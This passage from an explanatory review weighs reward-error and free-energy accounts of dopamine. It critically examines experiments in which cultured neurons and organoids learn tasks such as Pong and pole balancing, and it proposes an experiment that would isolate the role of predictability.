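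The accounts also differ over how the dopamine response moves from the reward to the cue. In the simplest reward-error models, it moves back gradually through the interval between them, whereas in FitzGerald and colleagues' simulations it jumps. They cite recordings that show a jump, but reward-error models can also produce one if they keep a fading memory of recent cues and update them all at once. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* cites small responses that do move back gradually in some tasks. According to *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, mice's responses to predicted rewards shrank within one session, but their responses to the cue took weeks to grow. This is a further difficulty for simple reward-error models, in which the two should change together.

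FitzGerald and colleagues list three things that the precision account does not yet explain: how dopamine affects the effort an animal will make, why dopamine is more closely linked to acting than to holding still, and why animals learn to avoid situations in which experimenters silence their dopamine neurons. A reward-error account easily explains the avoidance, because it treats a pause in dopamine firing as a signal that things went worse than predicted.

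In *Explanatory Pluralism* (2017), the philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright used dopamine to test the claim that free energy provides a single theory of the brain. They compared three established hypotheses: that dopamine carries pleasure, that it makes things wanted, and that it signals errors in predicted reward. They concluded that the evidence supported keeping several explanations, and that free-energy theorists had not shown that theirs should replace the rest. FitzGerald and colleagues had themselves written that no single computational theory was likely to explain everything dopamine does. The precision account can describe dopamine without reward, but that is no reason to think the concept of reward is unnecessary.

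### Dopamine signals that ignore value

Newer recordings have found dopamine signals that do not track reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the front of the striatum, dopamine followed errors in predicted reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site, regardless of the size of the reward.

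Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the tail's signal as an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a mouse goes left after a low tone half the time, going left produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. As expected under this interpretation, the signal shrank during training and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar tone with white noise. They excluded eight mice whose recordings responded to reward, taking this as a sign that the probe had missed the tail, and examined the brains of six of them to check. The same region also responds to threats, so the action error may not be its only signal.

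Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice did not change that choice, but over the session it made them more likely to repeat it when they heard the same kind of sound. This is hard to explain if dopamine there only sets confidence in the current plan. The idea that the mice falsely inferred a win doesn't explain it either, because stimulation when they learned the outcome had no effect. In this region at least, dopamine seems to make mice learn to repeat their choices.

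In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only the action error never solved the task. It kept choosing at random because it had only random choices to repeat. A learner with only the reward error mastered the task, and one with both errors learned faster. Similarly, silencing the tail in mice had little effect early in training and began to have a consistent effect once they were right more than 65% of the time. A habit can therefore continue without reward, but reward was needed to learn the right one.

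Dopamine can also signal errors in predicting events that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded from rats that learned to predict one neutral cue from another before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions as well as errors in predicted reward. This supports the broad idea that brains learn by correcting predictions of every kind, which Diederen and Fletcher (2020) trace through earlier work in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*. It does not favour precision in particular, because the rats' dopamine tracked the error.

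### Looking back for causes

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the standard account of learning, in which an animal that sees a light predicts juice and corrects the prediction afterwards. They proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that the animal instead starts from the juice and looks back for what came before it. In their theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

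Two later studies support learning of this kind. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one. If one mouse receives ten rewards in an hour and another receives a hundred, the first learns about ten times as much from each, so both learn about the same amount in the hour. Under a model that makes a fixed correction on every trial, the second mouse would learn far more. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that showing animals a cue without its usual outcome suppresses their response but leaves the memory intact. To erase the memory, experimenters had to deliver the outcome without the cue, as a theory in which learning starts from outcomes would predict.

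Defenders of the reward error have replied with experiments. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards between trials. Responses to the original cue weakened if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another cue came before them. Jeong and colleagues' model did not predict this difference. A reward-error model did, if it treated the wait between trials as a state with its own predicted reward. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* identifies neurons in the mouse striatum that drive dopamine release according to Schultz and colleagues' equation.

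Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, offer an account that seems closer to surprise minimisation. They find that the amount of information a cue carries about the timing of a reward predicts an animal's behaviour and is reflected in its dopamine release. But the information that matters in their theory is about when a reward will come. In Jeong and colleagues' theory, animals likewise look for the causes of outcomes that already matter to them. Both theories revise the explanation of how animals learn about rewards, but neither explains why those outcomes matter in the first place.

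## Cultured neurons trained with unpredictable stimulation

The animals in the dopamine experiments already wanted juice or water, so those experiments could not show whether learning needs an outcome that matters to the learner. Neurons grown in a dish allow a simpler test. They have no body to feed and no dopamine system, and the liquid around them supplies nutrients whatever they do. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* adds that cultures lack the attention and behavioural drives that complicate experiments on animals. If cultured neurons changed their activity only because this made their input more predictable, that would be good evidence that learning can happen without reward.

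### Neurons that move a paddle

The best-known attempt is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues built to test active inference and described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Brett Kagan works at Cortical Labs, an Australian company that develops such systems, and Friston was a co-author. The team grew about a million cortical neurons, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip with roughly 26,000 electrodes. The neurons' firing controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong.

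Eight electrodes in a sensory region delivered pulses to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. The chip also recorded firing in two sets of motor regions, and the paddle moved up or down depending on which set fired more. The software corrected for differences in the regions' usual activity but did not learn.

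After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered regular pulses at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds, and the game continued. After a miss, 5 Hz pulses arrived at random places and times for four seconds. A four-second pause followed, and then the ball set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues predicted that the neurons would come to hit the ball because hitting it kept their input predictable.

The analysis covered 399 sessions, 101 with mouse neurons and 138 with human neurons. The rest were controls: 80 with liquid but no cells, 42 in which neurons moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and 38 in which a computer moved it at random. Average rally length rose between the first 5 minutes and the last 15 only when neurons received information about the game. The probability of so large a change by chance was about 5 in 100 million for mouse neurons and far smaller for human ones.

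These probabilities depend on the number of sessions as well as the size of the change. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the number of sessions gives an effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Change from the first 5 to the last 15 minutes | Mouse neurons | Human neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rally length | +0.61 | +0.89 |
| Rallies of more than three hits | +0.55 | +0.88 |
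| Balls missed without a single hit | −0.27 | −0.51 |

Most of these effects are moderate or large, but the fall in missed balls was small for mouse neurons. If the changes in rally length followed a bell curve, about 73% of mouse sessions and 81% of human sessions would show an improvement. But the sessions came from only 9 mouse cultures and 11 human ones, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent evidence. The human neurons began worse than the empty dishes, so part of their improvement only brought them up to chance. Both human and mouse neurons later had longer average rallies than every control group, but neither kind reliably kept its improvement from one day to the next.

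### Random pulses, silence or no feedback

In a second experiment of 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. One group of cultures received the usual pulses. A second group received silence instead of random pulses after a miss, and no regular pulses after a hit. For a third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss and play continued.

Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved during a session. The effect size was about 0.5, assuming each of the 27 cultures in this group completed all nine planned sessions. In the last 15 minutes, the cultures with silent feedback did better than those with none, though by a smaller margin. Kagan and colleagues explain this order by predictability. Random pulses are the least predictable outcome of a miss. Silence is less disruptive, but the ball still restarts in a random direction. When the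 ball never restarts, its first direction determines its whole path, so a miss adds no uncertainty.

The order fits their explanation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of predictability, because the usual feedback after hits also differed from the feedback after misses in several other ways.

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stimulation | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
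| Pulse rate | 100 Hz | 5 Hz |
| Voltage | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| Electrodes | All eight together | Random ones |
| What happens next | Play continues | A 4-second pause, then a new ball |

Any of these differences could have changed the neurons' connections. Kagan and colleagues note that fast, regular pulses may stabilise connections, since high firing rates are known to strengthen them. They chose the higher voltage for pulses after a miss partly because it should force neurons to fire regardless of their state and so disrupt the culture more. On this account, the neurons would improve without predicting anything, because pulses after a hit preserve the activity that moved the paddle to the right place, while pulses after a miss break up the activity that failed.

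Other experiments show that the timing of pulses can change connections even without a task. *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation* reports an experiment on pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, in which the two neurons in a pair were stimulated 5 milliseconds apart. Stimulating them in one order strengthened the second neuron's response, and reversing the order weakened it. Pairs that received no stimulation did not change.

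Kagan and colleagues also used the entropy of the neurons' firing as a stand-in for surprise inside the cultures. Entropy rose after random pulses, as they had predicted. But irregular pulses should make firing more irregular in any tissue that responds to them, whether or not it expects anything. After an adjustment for the amount of firing, entropy was even higher after silence than after random pulses, and silence had not led to learning. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive.

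### Stopping the stimulation

Cultures can learn from feedback that contains no random pulses. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) credits Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom's *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons* (2001) with the first demonstration of feedback-driven learning in cultured cortical networks. In this kind of experiment, researchers stimulate a culture at a slow rate and stop as soon as it gives the response they want. Over many repetitions, the response comes sooner.

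Later researchers called this *learning by stimulation avoidance*. One explanation is that a network keeps changing while the pulses continue and stops changing when they stop, so it keeps the last arrangement it reached. Ashby's homeostat settled in much the same way, without using rewards or predictions.

Stimulation avoidance could also explain the main DishBrain result, because a miss brought four seconds of strong pulses and a hit avoided them. It explains the silent-feedback result less well. In that condition a miss switched the stimulation off, so cultures that avoided stimulation should have learned to miss. The cultures did not improve, but they still did better than those without feedback. This supports predictability only weakly, because a pause in stimulation might also affect the neurons in other ways.

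### The dispute over sentience

Most of the public argument about DishBrain concerned the word "sentience" in the paper's title. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter signed by thirty researchers, discusses why many scientists reacted negatively to the DishBrain paper despite favourable press coverage. Judging by the DishBrain team's reply, Balci and colleagues considered the terminology unsupported, accused the team of overselling the work and complained that the paper left out earlier research.

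In that reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) denied overselling and said they had used "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, which the DishBrain paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They conceded that the paper's introduction had omitted relevant citations and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

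Stating a definition does prevent misunderstanding, but this one is so broad that the homeostat, which responded to pushes by changing its own settings, would arguably count as sentient too. The choice of word also has no bearing on whether the improvement came from the predictability of the pulses or another of their properties, which the reply does not discuss.

### Predicting how connections change

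Another experiment tested free-energy minimisation without requiring the neurons to act. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) stimulated rat cortical neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals, each either on or off. They compare separating the signals to following one speaker at a noisy party.

The stimulation used 32 inputs in two groups of 16. Each input in the first group copied signal 1 with a probability of 75% and signal 2 otherwise, and the second group had the opposite proportions. When only signal 1 is on, an average of 12 inputs in the first group and 4 in the second are active. When only signal 2 is on, the averages are 4 and 12. The average total is 16 either way, so a neuron can tell the signals apart only by giving some inputs more weight than others. With repeated stimulation, some neurons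 came to respond mainly to signal 1 and others mainly to signal 2.

Isomura and colleagues then tried to predict this change. They fitted a simple network model to the neurons' responses at the start of training and worked out which generative model would make the network's activity equivalent to minimising free energy. From that generative model they calculated how the connections should change. The calculation predicted the course of learning and the neurons' later responses. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the signals, as a change in the network's prior beliefs would.

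This is a better test than fitting a model to behaviour afterwards, because later data could have contradicted the predictions. But it does not favour free energy over a more ordinary description. Isomura and colleagues had already proved that, for networks of this type, the cost function governing firing and changes in connections is mathematically the same as free energy. A biologist could make the same predictions from the rule for changing connections, which strengthens links between neurons that fire together and limits overall activity. The experiment supports that rule, and free energy is one way to interpret the rule.

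The neurons also had no influence on their input, so the experiment tested perception and not the pursuit of goals. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes a similar limit in a 2026 study, in which researchers stimulated brain tissue with patterns from a touch sensor but gave it no feedback. They do not present the result as a test of learning.

### Organoids that balance a pole

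In 2026, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz published a study of *brain organoids*, small three-dimensional pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The team connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The pole falls unless the cart keeps moving to stay beneath it. An earlier version of the study, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, describes the method in detail.

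Two neurons received pulses whose rates depended on the angle of the pole, and the difference in firing between two others pushed the cart left or right. Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. If the last five attempts averaged worse than the last twenty, the organoid received a brief burst of training pulses through a separate set of neurons. Robbins and colleagues compared three conditions in 15-minute cycles: no training pulses, pulses to five random neurons, and pulses to two neurons chosen by an algorithm.

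The algorithm gave each training neuron a value based on how long the pole stayed up after the neuron received pulses. For example, if a neuron has a value of 20 and the pole then stays up for 30 seconds, the neuron's value rises to 20 + 0.3 × (30 − 20) = 23, and the algorithm selects it more often.

A cycle counted as proficient if its better attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a standard that a random controller reached only 1% of the time.

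| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Chosen by the algorithm, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) compares a 46% success rate for the algorithm with 4.5% for random training. The 46% figure matches the runs that used the algorithm in every cycle, so 22.8% is the fairer comparison. Even then, the conditions are not quite equivalent, because the algorithm stimulated two neurons at a time and random training stimulated five.

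The improvement depended on communication between neurons. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026), NBQX and APV, two drugs that block receptors for the brain's main excitatory messenger, abolished it. Performance also returned to its starting level after a 45-minute rest.

The biologist Keith Hengen, who did not take part in the study, told UC Santa Cruz that the organoids had no dopamine, no body to sustain and no goals to pursue. He concluded that the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it does not mean that the tissue learned without reward. The algorithm used balancing time as a reward, in the ordinary sense of reinforcement learning, to decide which neurons to stimulate. The organoid received only the resulting pulses, with no measure of how well it was performing.

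The random condition is more relevant to DishBrain, because Robbins and colleagues modelled it partly on Kagan and colleagues' feedback. Random pulses after a run of poor attempts improved balancing only slightly compared with no pulses, and the difference was barely significant. This suggests that unpredictable stimulation by itself produces little learning. However, the experiment did not directly replicate DishBrain, because the organoids received no regular pulses after success and the random pulses did not follow every failure.

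Robbins and colleagues also cite a report that even a hydrogel, a water-filled plastic with no cells, can improve at Pong when connected to electrodes. Longer rallies alone therefore don't show that a culture minimises surprise, or even that it learns as a brain does.

### A larger search with the same feedback

The largest study so far, *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), comes from Cortical Labs and Honda. It used 26 cultures of human neurons to steer a simulated agent towards food on a 6-by-6 grid. The neurons received pulses at one of three rates, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Firing in three regions decided whether the agent turned left, turned right or moved forward.

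A computer calculated a reward at each step: +2 for reaching the food, −0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise the change in the strength of the smell. If the reward was positive, the neurons received five regular bursts at 100 Hz. If not, they received random pulses. Both kinds of feedback had the same duration and pulse strength, which removes two of the differences in DishBrain. The number of pulses could still differ, because five 80-millisecond bursts at 100 Hz deliver 40 pulses to an electrode, while eight seconds of random pulses at 3 to 25 Hz could deliver 24 to 200 to an active one.

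Over about 4,000 hours, Zhou and colleagues tested 1,296 ways of presenting the smell signal, varying properties such as the strength and rate of the pulses. In the best 10% of configurations in the final stage, the neurons' choices matched the smell signal 35% of the time in the first episode and 42% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. These figures somewhat overstate the neurons' performance, because Zhou and colleagues picked the configurations by their scores. But the match did not improve when they replayed the same recordings with the three motor regions swapped, and dishes without neurons stayed far below chance.

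The neurons also outscored an artificial reinforcement learner given the same number of training steps. That comparison measures how fast each one learns, not what drives the learning. Zhou and colleagues used the same feedback rule throughout, so the search provides no evidence on whether predictability matters. They list feedback among the things to vary next.

### An experiment that would isolate predictability

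To isolate predictability, researchers would have to deliver the same pulses after hits and misses and change only how well the neurons could predict them. They could do this with a cue, like the warning light that came on before Weiss's rats were shocked. Suppose the chip can deliver eight bursts that differ in pattern but not in length, voltage or number of pulses, and that one of eight cue pulses precedes each burst. After a hit, each cue is always followed by its own burst, whereas after a miss all eight bursts are equally likely to follow any cue. The cues and bursts all occur equally often in both cases, but for a culture that has learned the cues, the surprise of the burst is 0 nats after a hit and 2.08 nats after a miss. The ball should restart in a random direction after hits as well, so that its movement does not make misses less predictable.

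In half of the cultures, the experimenters should reverse the rule, so that the predictable bursts follow misses. If the neurons minimise surprise, these cultures should get worse at the game. If strong or rapid pulses cause the learning, reversing the rule should make no difference, because the pulses are the same. A third group should receive recordings of another culture's feedback, which would show whether the pulses improve play even when they do not depend on the neurons' activity. Kagan and colleagues suggest a similar control for future work.

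The experimenters would first have to check that cultures can learn the cues, since otherwise a negative result would mean little. They should also base their statistics on the number of cultures, not the number of sessions. Active inference predicts that cultures would learn to miss the ball in order to receive predictable bursts, while a reward theorist would have no reason to expect this. If it happened, the reward theorist could still explain it afterwards by saying that predictability is rewarding to neurons.
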